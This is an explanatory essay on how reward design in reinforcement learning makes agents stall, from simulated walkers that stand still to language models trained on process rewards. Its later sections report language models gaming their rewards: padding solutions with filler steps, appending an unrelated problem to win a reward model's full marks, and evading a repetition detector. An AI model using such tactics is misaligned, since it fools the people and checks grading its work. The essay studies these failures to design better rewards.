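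Another result in the same study allows a rough estimate. Walkers trained with the default bonus averaged about 2,460 points, at most 1,000 of them from the bonus, so they earned at least 1.46 points per step in other ways. With a bonus of 5, a walker that moved this well and stayed up for 1,000 steps would earn about 6,460 points, compared with roughly 5,000 for standing still. So standing still wasn't the best policy for a skilled walker, even with the larger bonus.

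Standing still may be the best policy for a beginner. With a bonus of c per step, working at a risk p per step of ending the episode is better than resting only if the extra reward per step exceeds cγp/(1 − γ). At the study's γ of 0.99, if walking earns an extra 1.46 per step, it is better than standing when the robot falls less than about once in 68 steps with a bonus of 1, or once in 340 steps with a bonus of 5. A robot that falls more often should stand still if those are its only two options. It could earn more by learning to fall less, but it has to accept a lower reward while it practices.

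The result for a bonus of 0 seems to contradict Mania and colleagues, who trained their robots successfully after removing the bonus. But the two experiments used different simulators, and the walker in *Learning to Locomote* also lost reward for unnecessary collisions and for bending its joints close to their limits. Such penalties can make falling early worthwhile. The algorithms also differ, since TD3 learns from individual steps while Mania and colleagues' algorithm compares whole episodes. We don't know from these studies which difference mattered, so we can't say in general whether a walking robot needs a bonus.

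Three values on one robot also can't show where between 1 and 5 the walker stops walking. *Learning to Locomote* cautions that other algorithms and more realistic robots may behave differently. In 2026, Na and Lee were still worried about agents standing still, so they left the survival reward out for their four-legged Ant.

### One long footstep

A 2019 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, gave contestants a simulated human body with 22 muscles and asked them to make it follow a map of target velocities with as little effort as possible. Akimov (2019), in *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation*, gives the total reward for the first round as

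Σ r_alive + Σ (w_step · r_step − w_vel · c_vel − w_eff · c_eff)

The first sum adds a living reward at every time step. The second adds a reward for each footstep, minus penalties for moving at the wrong velocity and for muscle effort. The w terms are weights that the organizers chose.

The contestant luckeciano complained in *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?* that an agent could exploit this reward without walking. The reward for a footstep grew with its duration, so the agent could make one footstep last the whole episode. At first luckeciano also believed that the target velocity was zero at the starting position, so an agent that stayed there would avoid the velocity penalty. After an organizer asked about this, luckeciano admitted the mistake but stood by the complaint. In one test, an agent took a single footstep, earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to the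 penalties.

From this, luckeciano concluded that an agent could get almost all the available reward without leaving its starting position, and that some of the top entries might not walk at all. The first claim was probably too strong. Agents that Akimov trained to move scored about 140 and 160 points with the velocity penalty switched off, about three times what the single footstep earned before penalties. The settings may have differed in other ways, but standing still doesn't look like the best policy here either.

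The organizers changed the reward for the second round. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, the competition's official page, listed a new reward function on October 6, 2019. Seungmoon Song, one of the organizers, opened a forum thread for contestants to discuss it before the round began on October 14. The new function still rewarded staying alive and taking new footsteps, but added a bonus for staying near the target for two to four seconds. An organizer had thanked luckeciano for the clarification and suggestion, but the organizers didn't mention the complaint when they announced the change, so we can't tell whether it influenced them.

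After the change, standing at the start earned very little compared with completing the task. The forum post *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward* describes a fixed set of muscle commands that earned about 60 points. Its author tuned them by hand in about an hour to keep the body standing as long as possible. Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation* that the top three of 323 teams completed the task, each with more than 1,300 points out of 1,500.

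The agents behind them scored far lower. The results on AIcrowd show 285 points for fourth place and about 63 for eighth, which is close to the score for fixed muscle commands. But the lower-placed agents weren't necessarily all standing still. *NeurIPS Learn to Move Competition* is by the sixth-place contestant, whose agent could walk but couldn't stop properly at the target.

### The same reward with a different learner

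Akimov's own training provides more direct evidence about stalling. Early in training, his agents stood still, so he added a reward for pelvis speed in any direction. He then trained two agents with the same reward and settings. One estimated a single value for the total reward, while the other estimated a separate value for each part, such as the speed bonus or the penalty for crossing its legs, and combined these values to choose its actions.

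The agent with a single estimate spent its first 30 hours learning to stand with minimal effort and take small steps with its right leg. Its score then dropped before the agent learned to move, and eventually leveled off at about 140. The agent with separate estimates began learning to move at the start of training and reached a score of about 160.

Both agents had the same reward, so standing can't have been the best policy for only one of them. The drop in score also fits a local optimum, since an agent has to give up some of its reward for standing while it learns to walk. But Akimov seems to have trained each agent only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

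Both agents used SAC, an algorithm that rewards a policy for acting as randomly as it can while still doing the task. One of the agents stood still for 30 hours despite its random actions. Even if Mania and colleagues are right that a survival bonus suits policies with random actions, the randomness at best reduces the risk of stalling.

Akimov also tried a bonus for bending the knees. When its weight was high, the agents quickly got stuck with their knees permanently bent, and when the weight was low, they ignored the bonus. He removed the bonus instead of looking for a weight in between.

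### Getting the agent to move first

If standing still is only a place where learning stops, a designer may be able to get the agent past it without touching the bonus. *Learning to Locomote* gives an example with a different kind of motor control. Normally the agent chooses how hard each joint should turn. In this version, it chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller computes the turning force

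τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d · q̇

where q is the joint's current angle, q̄ the target angle, q̇ the speed at which the joint is turning, and k_p and k_d are fixed numbers. The agent can now stand by choosing the same suitable angles at every step. This is easy to learn and collects the survival bonus, so agents got stuck in it more often than with direct control of the force.

The problem was worst for the two-legged walker, so the researchers trained it for 180,000 steps from a wider range of starting poses, drawing each joint's angle at random between 30% of its lower limit and 30% of its upper limit. Once it had learned a basic gait, they returned to the usual, nearly identical starting poses. This helped, probably in part because holding one fixed set of joint angles doesn't keep the walker upright from every pose, so it has to learn to step.

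The sixth-placed contestant in the 2019 competition also started training episodes mid-stride. To encourage exploration, the contestant trained five small networks to predict the body's next pose and rewarded the agent when their predictions varied. The measure of variation also favored poses in which the legs differ, such as mid-stride, over a motionless, symmetrical stance. The contestant reported that this reward made learning significantly faster, but the final agent combined it with many other changes.

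Song and colleagues report that the winning team instead trained its agent on an easier order of tasks, first running fast, then running more slowly, and finally walking at a normal speed. This led to more natural walking than training at normal speed from the start. They think this is because a body can run very fast in only a few ways, most of them close to a human sprint, but can move slowly in many awkward ways that are hard to improve.

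## Does the sign of the reward alone decide how long an agent stays?

A penalty on every step can teach a robot to fall over, and a large bonus can teach it to stand still. These examples suggest that agents with positive rewards stay and agents with negative rewards leave. Imitation learning is a good test of this rule because the agent learns its reward from demonstrations, and the reward's sign often comes from a formula chosen without considering episode length.

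### A reward from a classifier

In adversarial imitation learning, researchers record an expert, such as a person steering a robot arm, and train a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. For each step, which consists of a state and an action, the classifier outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it learns to act in ways that the classifier can't tell apart from the expert's. The two train in turns, with the classifier learning from the agent's latest behavior.

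Researchers commonly use one of three formulas to turn D into a reward.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give higher rewards to steps that look more like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is always positive, log D is always negative, and their sum can be either. Since the agent normally gets 0 after the episode ends, the positive formula includes something like a living reward and the negative one includes something like a penalty per step.

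### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use a three-state example to show how the positive formula can make an agent loop. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step back from 2 to 1 has a D near 0 and earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it.

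If moving from 1 to 2 earns a and the last step earns b, the returns are

Expert's path: a + γb

One extra loop: a + 0 + γ²a + γ³b

The expert's path is better only if

a < b(1 − γ²)/γ

With γ at 0.99, a has to be less than about 0.02 times b.

We can find a and b by counting steps. Half of the expert's steps go from 1 to 2 and half go to the goal. For an agent that makes one extra loop, the shares are a half and a quarter. An ideal classifier therefore outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 for the last step. Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards as 0.30 and 0.477, so a is 63% of b and the extra loop earns a higher return, about 1.06 against 0.77. They use base-10 logarithms, but natural logarithms would multiply every reward by 2.3 and leave the comparison unchanged.

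Looping forever returns about 15. If the agent never takes the last step, D for that step approaches 1 and its reward grows without limit, which could in principle lead the agent to the goal. But the reward would have to reach about 15, which requires D to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the sharp growth near 1 makes learning unstable and describes a method that caps the reward, which also limits the reward for finishing.

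Even a perfect classifier can still make stalling worth more than finishing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes one that gives R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the end can finish and earn R, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever. Alternating is worth γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R when the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. When γ is 0.99, alternating is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

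### What the positive formula does without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues also trained the one-legged Hopper with an untrained classifier that output 0.5 at every step. The positive formula gave the same reward each time, so the agent received a living reward but no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

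The agent may have earned this score without learning to hop. Hopper's survival bonus is 1 per step (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*), so standing still for 1,000 steps would score about the same.

The positive formula failed when the agent had to be quick. In one task, a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible. In a second task, it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual reality headsets controlled the arm to demonstrate the behavior, but the agent didn't learn to match them even with 600 demonstrations.

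### Giving the end a reward of its own

A reward of 0.30 per step keeps an agent going only because the agent gets 0 after the end. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore let the classifier score the state after the end too. They add a marker to the agent's inputs that switches from 0 to 1 when the episode ends, and set all the other inputs to 0 from then on. The last step is then worth

r(last step) + γ · r(end)/(1 − γ)

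where r(end) is the learned reward for each step after the end. They let the algorithm learn this total gradually, because computing it directly from the formula made training much less stable.

In the arm tasks, the demonstrations include the state after the episode ends, but a looping agent rarely reaches it. The classifier gives that state a high D, so the agent gains by finishing. In Hopper, a good expert should never fall. If it doesn't, the state after a fall appears only in the agent's data and gets a low D, so the agent gains by staying up.

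In the three-state example, suppose the agent also gets 0.30 for each step after it finishes. From state 2, finishing is then worth about 30, and looping forever is worth about 15. Every reward is still positive, but the agent should now finish.

With the new method, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks from the same kind of demonstrations. The learned reward for the end may not fully explain this result, because Kostrikov and colleagues' full algorithm uses the combined formula instead of the positive one.

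### When an episode can end in several ways

The marker for the end is the same whether the agent succeeded or failed. Jena and colleagues suspected that this would cause trouble in tasks with more than one ending, and tested it on five small grids:

- **Empty:** walk to a goal square.
- **DoorKey:** fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal.
- **GoToDoor:** open the red door. Opening any of the four doors ends the episode.
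- **RedBlueDoors:** open the red door and then the blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
- **DistShift:** reach the goal without touching lava, which also ends the episode.

The agents learned from 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table gives their success rates, along with those of agents whose classifier always output 0.5.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
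|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, untrained classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, untrained classifier | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Combined | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward formula, agents kept going until the time limit in every task. A constant penalty was enough to solve the Empty task without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, the same penalty made the agent head for the nearest door, whatever its color.

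The negative formula with a trained classifier did much better than the constant penalty. Every step still had a negative reward, but the rewards usually differed enough between steps to steer the agent to the right ending.

The learned reward for the end did worst in GoToDoor. If γ is 0.99, the reward after the end counts 99 times as much as the reward for the step that opens the door. An agent that opens the wrong door loses some reward on that step but still gets all the reward after the end. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which learns only from fresh data, while the original also reuses old data. They also trained only three agents per method, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

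They call the combined formula neutral because a wrong step can cancel the reward for a right one. If a perfect classifier gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other, alternating between wrong and right actions just before the end is worth −R/(1 + γ) and finishing is worth R, so the agent should finish whatever the value of γ.

### The same sign with different results

The combined formula did much worse in Wang and Li's (2021) *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, which compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five expert demonstrations per task and five training runs per formula. The table shows five of the formulas, with scores scaled so that the expert gets about 1.

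| Task | −log(1 − D) | D | e^D | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 1.11 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes last a fixed number of steps, and all five formulas worked about equally well. The other four tasks can end early when the robot fails. In those tasks, the negative formula failed completely, and the combined formula did not do well in any.

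But an always-positive reward didn't guarantee learning either. D and e^D are both always positive and rank steps in the same order, yet agents trained with D matched the expert on Ant while those trained with e^D learned nothing useful. The reward e^D ranges from 1 for the least convincing step to about 2.7 for the most convincing, so an agent that doesn't resemble the expert at all can still collect more than a third of the highest reward, instead of the nothing it would get with D. Wang and Li suspect that this minimum reward harms early training, but they don't say whether the agents stood still.

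The learning algorithm also mattered. On BipedalWalker, the combined formula did poorly with PPO, which was used for the results in the table, but very well with TD3.

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people think. Their tasks are a weak test of this, because in at least five of the six an agent can't end the episode by succeeding. A reward for staying longer did no harm in those tasks, although it did on the grids and with the Kuka arm.

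### A good classifier can make the reward negative

The combined formula can give rewards of either sign, but they tend to be negative early in training because, as Kostrikov and colleagues explain, a classifier can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert. If most of the agent's steps have a D of 0.1, it loses about 2.2 on each of them and does better by ending the episode. Jena and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this case, because they assume that the agent has already earned R on every earlier step.

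*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes a recent case of this problem. Simulated drivers learn from recordings of real traffic, and their reward depends on a classifier that tries to tell them apart from real drivers. An episode ends when a driver hits another car or leaves the road. As the classifier improves, the average reward falls and drivers have less reason to avoid a crash. To correct this, the method tracks the average reward during training and adds an offset that brings it to a chosen target. If the average is −2 and the target is 0.5, the offset is 2.5 per step. This offset is a living reward that grows as the classifier gets better at spotting the simulated drivers.

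*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that a near-perfect classifier can make the reward almost constant. If D is 0.001 for everything the agent does, the reward log D is about −6.9 at every step. The agent then learns nothing about how to imitate the expert but still has a strong incentive to end the episode.

Some newer methods don't use this kind of classifier but still have to account for the reward's sign. The reward in *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) is e^(−h), which is always positive, and h is low for steps that resemble the expert's. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) warn that agents with positive learned rewards may stay alive and never complete a task that ends on success.

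Scherer and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0.5, a large robot-control model, on tasks such as threading and making coffee. Their learned reward is normally positive for actions that resemble the demonstrations, negative for wrong actions in familiar states and zero in unfamiliar ones. They subtracted the highest reward found in the demonstrations from every reward and clipped the result so that all rewards were negative. Success on the threading task rose from 14% to 92%, and a real robot took about 28 minutes to learn to push a cube along a track. Their comparisons don't isolate the effect of making the rewards negative, so we can't tell how often the agents would have stalled without this change.

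### Agents that stay up although every step costs them

Li and colleagues found agents that did the opposite of what the sign of their reward would predict. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they treat actions missing from the recordings as bad.

The agents learned from recordings of Hopper in which the true rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs turns Hopper's bonus for staying up into a penalty. The table shows the average number of steps the agents stayed up after training with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm. One set of recordings came from a robot moving at random, and the other came from a moderately skilled robot.

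| Reward in the recordings | Random robot | Moderately skilled robot |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 79 | 808 |
| True reward, falls removed | 567 | 840 |
| Zero, falls removed | 714 | 1,000 |
| Random numbers, falls removed | 553 | 999 |
| Reversed reward, falls removed | 959 | 998 |

The robots in the recordings had stayed up for about 22 and 457 steps. The agents with the reversed reward stayed up far longer, even though falling would have ended their penalties.

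Much of the effect comes from how Li and colleagues prepared the data. They took all the recordings with wrong rewards and removed the steps in which Hopper fell. Removing the falls from the random robot's recordings raised the average from 79 to 567 steps even with the true reward. Results also varied a lot between training runs, so the gap between 567 and 714 may be due to chance.

Suppose the agent loses 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so staying up forever gives a return of −100. If the recordings include falls, the agent can learn that it loses nothing more after a fall, so falling at once is better. Without the falls, it has no data on what happens next. Li and colleagues' settings let the estimated value of an unknown outcome drop as low as −200, and at that value staying up looks better. The reward per step is the same in both cases, but the agent's estimate of what follows a fall differs.

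Pessimism can also make an agent finish when its rewards favor delay. Li and colleagues tested agents on 15 robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a door. Success ended the episode, while failed attempts ran for 500 steps. The random and reversed rewards were never negative, so failed attempts generally had much higher totals than successful ones. Yet agents trained with ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, generally succeeded at least as often as agents that simply copied the recordings. The recordings mark success as a final state where the agent can safely remain, but they don't show what happens after step 500 of a failed attempt.

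These results depend on the algorithm and the data. With two other popular algorithms, agents trained on the random robot's recordings with the reversed reward fell sooner, after about 12 steps with IQL and about 6 with CQL. In HalfCheetah, where every recording has the same length, wrong rewards mostly produced agents no better than the robots in the recordings. Li and colleagues also used the true scores to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, so the true reward still had some influence on agents trained with wrong rewards.

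They warn that pessimism can also make an agent behave badly even with the right reward, because the agent stays close to its recordings. For example, if the recordings mostly show a robot waiting at its dock, a pessimistic agent may keep waiting there even without a living reward.

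## Do language models add steps when each step is rewarded?

A language model controls how long its answers are, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models sets the discount factor γ to 1. The stalling threshold, (1 − γ)G, is then 0, so even a tiny constant reward for each reasoning step would make a longer answer worth more.

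Process rewards can have this effect. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a solution, for example by estimating the probability that the step is correct. The simplest way to train on these scores is to add them to the reward for a right final answer:

total reward = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K + w × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0)

Here s_k is the score for step k, K is the number of steps and w is the weight of the final answer. Suppose w is 5, a useful step scores 0.9 and a filler step, which adds nothing to the solution, scores 0.2.

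| Answer | Step scores | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps, right answer | 2.7 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Three useful and 20 filler steps, right answer | 6.7 | 5 | 11.7 |
| Three useful and 60 filler steps, wrong answer | 14.7 | 0 | 14.7 |

The wrong answer receives the highest total reward. In general, an extra step with an average score of m raises the expected total unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than m/5. A filler step that scores 0.2 therefore raises the expected total unless it lowers accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

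Like a living reward, step rewards stop when the episode ends, which creates a survival bias. But step rewards vary with what the model writes, so training can favor whichever kinds of step score well. Because every step adds text, the model stalls by writing more rather than by staying in the same state.

Discounting doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to add steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that sums the step scores but gives earlier steps less weight. If every step scores r, the total for K steps is r(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ). When γ is below 1, the total has a limit, but each extra step still brings it closer to that limit.

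### Steps that solve nothing

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this kind of padding when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on math problems. They rewarded correct answers and added the sum of a process reward model's scores to that reward. During training, the model's solutions became much longer, with many more steps.

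In one problem, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It began with five sensible steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. Three of these scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The total reward was 146.42. Since a step can't score more than 1 and a right answer added at most 5, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

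The five sensible steps and a right answer would have earned about 9.8, so padding was the better policy under this reward. The humanoid, by contrast, stood still even though walking would have earned more.

The reward model gave the filler low scores, but each score is a probability and can't be negative, so even a step that is almost certainly wrong adds something to the total. The way Gao and colleagues labeled the training data may also have raised the filler's scores. They had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. A pointless step that follows correct steps can easily pass this test.

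A fixed penalty per step doesn't solve the problem if filler scores more than the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 would leave all three of those filler steps with a positive reward. A penalty of 0.5 would leave none of them with a positive reward, but repeating a correct step that scores 0.95 would still add 0.45. Gao and colleagues tested made-up solutions with repeated steps and found that these could still score higher than the correct solution under a length penalty.

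### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip replaces each score s_k with

min(s_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold the designer chooses. A step that scores above η earns 0, and any other step loses reward. An extra step can then never raise the total.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0, because the reward for the final answer already covers it. For a solution with five steps, the sum is

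(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₄) + s₄ + 0 = s₁

The later scores cancel, much as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. This happens whenever there are at least two steps, so the process rewards can never total more than 1. The rewards from step k onward add up to s_k, so a step gets credit for its own score but not for the number of steps that follow it.

The rewards added by shaping sum to a term that the agent can't influence, but those added by Delta sum to the score of the first step, which the model writes itself. Training can therefore still favor a first step that only looks good, though this can add at most 1 to the total reward, compared with 5 for a right answer.

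The table shows the three rules applied to the five sensible steps in the example, with and without the three filler steps. The threshold for Clip is 0.9.

| Rule | Five sensible steps | With three filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Clip | 0 | −2.25 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Clip penalizes filler, while Delta only stops rewarding it. But under Clip, a model that often writes low-scoring steps can reduce its penalty by leaving some out, even ones it needs. The reward for a right answer has to outweigh this termination bias.

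Gao and colleagues then trained the model with each rule and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first pass through the training data, and later passes made the model worse. Clip and Delta prevented this decline, but even together they raised the score by less than one point over a reward for right answers alone. The combination also improved most results on five other models, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

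### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Summed scores can also teach a model to leave out the solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-step answer from its training runs. The first three steps planned the solution, and the other six tried to carry it out but contained several mistakes, which the process reward model scored negatively.

In reinforcement learning, each step normally gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. The answer's three planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while its six solution steps all received negative credits. Training therefore made planning more likely and attempting a solution less likely, so the model learned to keep thinking without solving anything. The answer would have earned 2.71 if it had stopped after the plan, more than the 2.54 it earned in full.

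Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that an answer is worth only as much as its worst step. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get 0. Adding a step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In practice, they multiply each score by a weight:

weight of step i = e^(−sᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(−sⱼ/T) over all steps)

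The experiments used T = 0.1. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the last step gets more than 99% of the weight, so the weighted sum is close to the lowest score.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 math problems and measured its average accuracy on five sets of test problems.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
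| Process scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Process scores, minimum, plus right answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |
| Process scores, sum | About 30% after 80 training steps |

When the reward was the sum of the process scores, training collapsed after 25 steps, with or without an added reward for right answers. Using the minimum process score instead, the model reached the same accuracy as it did when rewarded only for right answers, in about 30% of the training steps.

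Nearly all of the improvement to 53.3% came from one contest, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four test sets, the three successful versions all averaged between 45% and 46%. The advantage of the minimum over the sum is much larger and doesn't depend on one contest.

The minimum doesn't stop every kind of padding. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores on another model, it began to write long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. They then used a repetition detector to mark heavily repetitive answers as wrong, but this did little to help because the model repeated itself in ways the detector missed.

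### Averages can inflate the number of steps too

Dividing the summed scores by the number of steps looks like an easy remedy, since a hundred perfect steps then earn no more than one. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried this with the reward

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the reward model marks as correct, and y is 1 if it judges the final answer correct and 0 if not.

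The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but later took 39, breaking basic additions into several calculations. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using step scores, and this one gave the lowest accuracy.

Splitting correct steps raises the reward because mistakes then make up a smaller share of the steps. If one step in four is wrong, k/n is 0.75. If the model splits each of the three correct steps into three, nine steps in ten are correct and k/n rises to 0.9. This adds only 0.06 to the reward, but the training method compares each answer's reward with those of 15 other answers to the same question and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. A small advantage can therefore have a large effect when the other rewards are nearly equal.

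### Merging everything into one step

The same team saw the opposite behavior when each correct step earned 1/K and each wrong step earned −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the answer. The model learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of step markers.

An answer with ten correct steps earns 0.1 per step, for a total of 1, and an answer with one correct step also earns 1. Training still favors the one-step answer because the method subtracts the average reward per step from every step. If it compares only these two answers, they have 11 steps and a total reward of 2, so the average is about 0.18. After the subtraction, the ten-step answer totals about −0.82 and the one-step answer about 0.82. Merging steps was also safer because the reward model usually marked the opening part of a merged solution as correct.

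Cheng and colleagues had a similar failure with the minimum rule when they subtracted an average for each step. An answer with more steps lost more than one with the same total and fewer steps, and their model learned to write a single, very long step. They avoided this by computing the average over the maximum permitted length, so the amount subtracted no longer depended on how an answer was split into steps. Naik and colleagues' warning about using reward centering in tasks that end also applies here.

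Cheng and colleagues' model also stopped writing steps, but for a different reason. When they trained it on process scores alone, it eventually wrote "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model gave these openings high scores because it processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow. This began after about 270 training steps, even with the minimum rule. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

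### Agents that call tools

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, such as calculators, search engines and databases, over many turns. Rewarding each turn or call can lead agents to add more of them, just as rewarding each step of reasoning can lead models to add steps. But agents can also make too many calls simply because there is no penalty for extra ones.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained an agent on chemistry questions that needed 3.15 tool calls on average. One reward they describe is the share of the necessary calls that the agent made. This reward can't exceed 1 however many calls the agent makes, so it isn't a living reward. But an extra call doesn't lower the reward and might be necessary, so an agent can score well by calling every tool it has. Dariani and colleagues list excessive tool calls and runs that don't finish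 among the failures that different reward designs caused.

Their remedy was an F1 score, which also falls when the agent makes unnecessary calls:

F1 = 2 × (matching calls) / (calls made + calls needed)

An agent that needs three calls and makes exactly those three gets an F1 score of 1. If it makes 18 calls that include the three, it still finds everything it needs, but its F1 score falls to 6/21, or about 0.29. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) proposes a looser limit that penalizes only the calls beyond a budget. A task that needs four calls might have a budget of six, which leaves room for one or two failed attempts.

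Agents can also exploit rewards for good working habits. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model judges whether an agent has such habits, for example whether it repeatedly fixes its code and retests it. An agent could pass this check by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The method therefore adds a reward for each tool call, which is −1 for behavior such as pointless repetition and 0 otherwise. Like Clip, this added reward can discourage bad steps without rewarding extra steps.

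The effect of a tool reward can also depend on whether the agent gets it after a wrong answer. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to use tools when judging long answers, and normally rewards the right choice of tool only if the final judgment is correct. The model searched far too much when the researchers removed that condition, and searched too little and became less accurate when they removed the tool reward. These results give some support to the view that agents need an incentive to keep going, as long as the incentive depends on success.

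Even a bonus that depends on success may encourage tool use without improving it much. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), models could zoom in on part of an image before answering a question about it. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool led to more helpful calls, but also to more calls that spoiled answers the model would otherwise have got right. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that a bonus for successful tool use quickly made a model rely on its tools, but that pushing use toward 100% improved accuracy only slightly.

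### Rewarding only the final answer

If the only reward is 1 for a right answer and there is no discounting (γ = 1), a right answer gets the same reward whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000. Padding adds no reward, so training on final outcomes avoids the step inflation that process scores cause. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that outcome rewards can outperform process rewards in this kind of training, partly because process rewards are noisier and easier to exploit.

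Answers may still grow longer because extra reasoning sometimes helps, and because the reward doesn't penalize padding, they may grow longer than necessary. Yang and colleagues describe methods that cut off long answers or penalize them. They also suggest setting γ below 1, which few researchers have tried. At 0.999 per token, a right answer would be worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000. This would strongly encourage short answers but might also discourage useful reasoning.

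The outcome also has to be hard to fake. Rahman and colleagues trained models on a reward model's score for the whole answer, without checking the answer against the known solution. The models learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the reward model gave full marks for that one. Accuracy on the actual problems fell to almost zero. Training worked after the team required a single final answer with nothing after it. Their best model then averaged 47.4% on six test sets, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers.

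Agents can also call tools without using the results in their reasoning. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes this in search agents that were rewarded for a valid format and a right answer. The agents also overused one tool or one standard form of request. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a reward based only on the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained, and lists checks on individual tool calls as a possible remedy.

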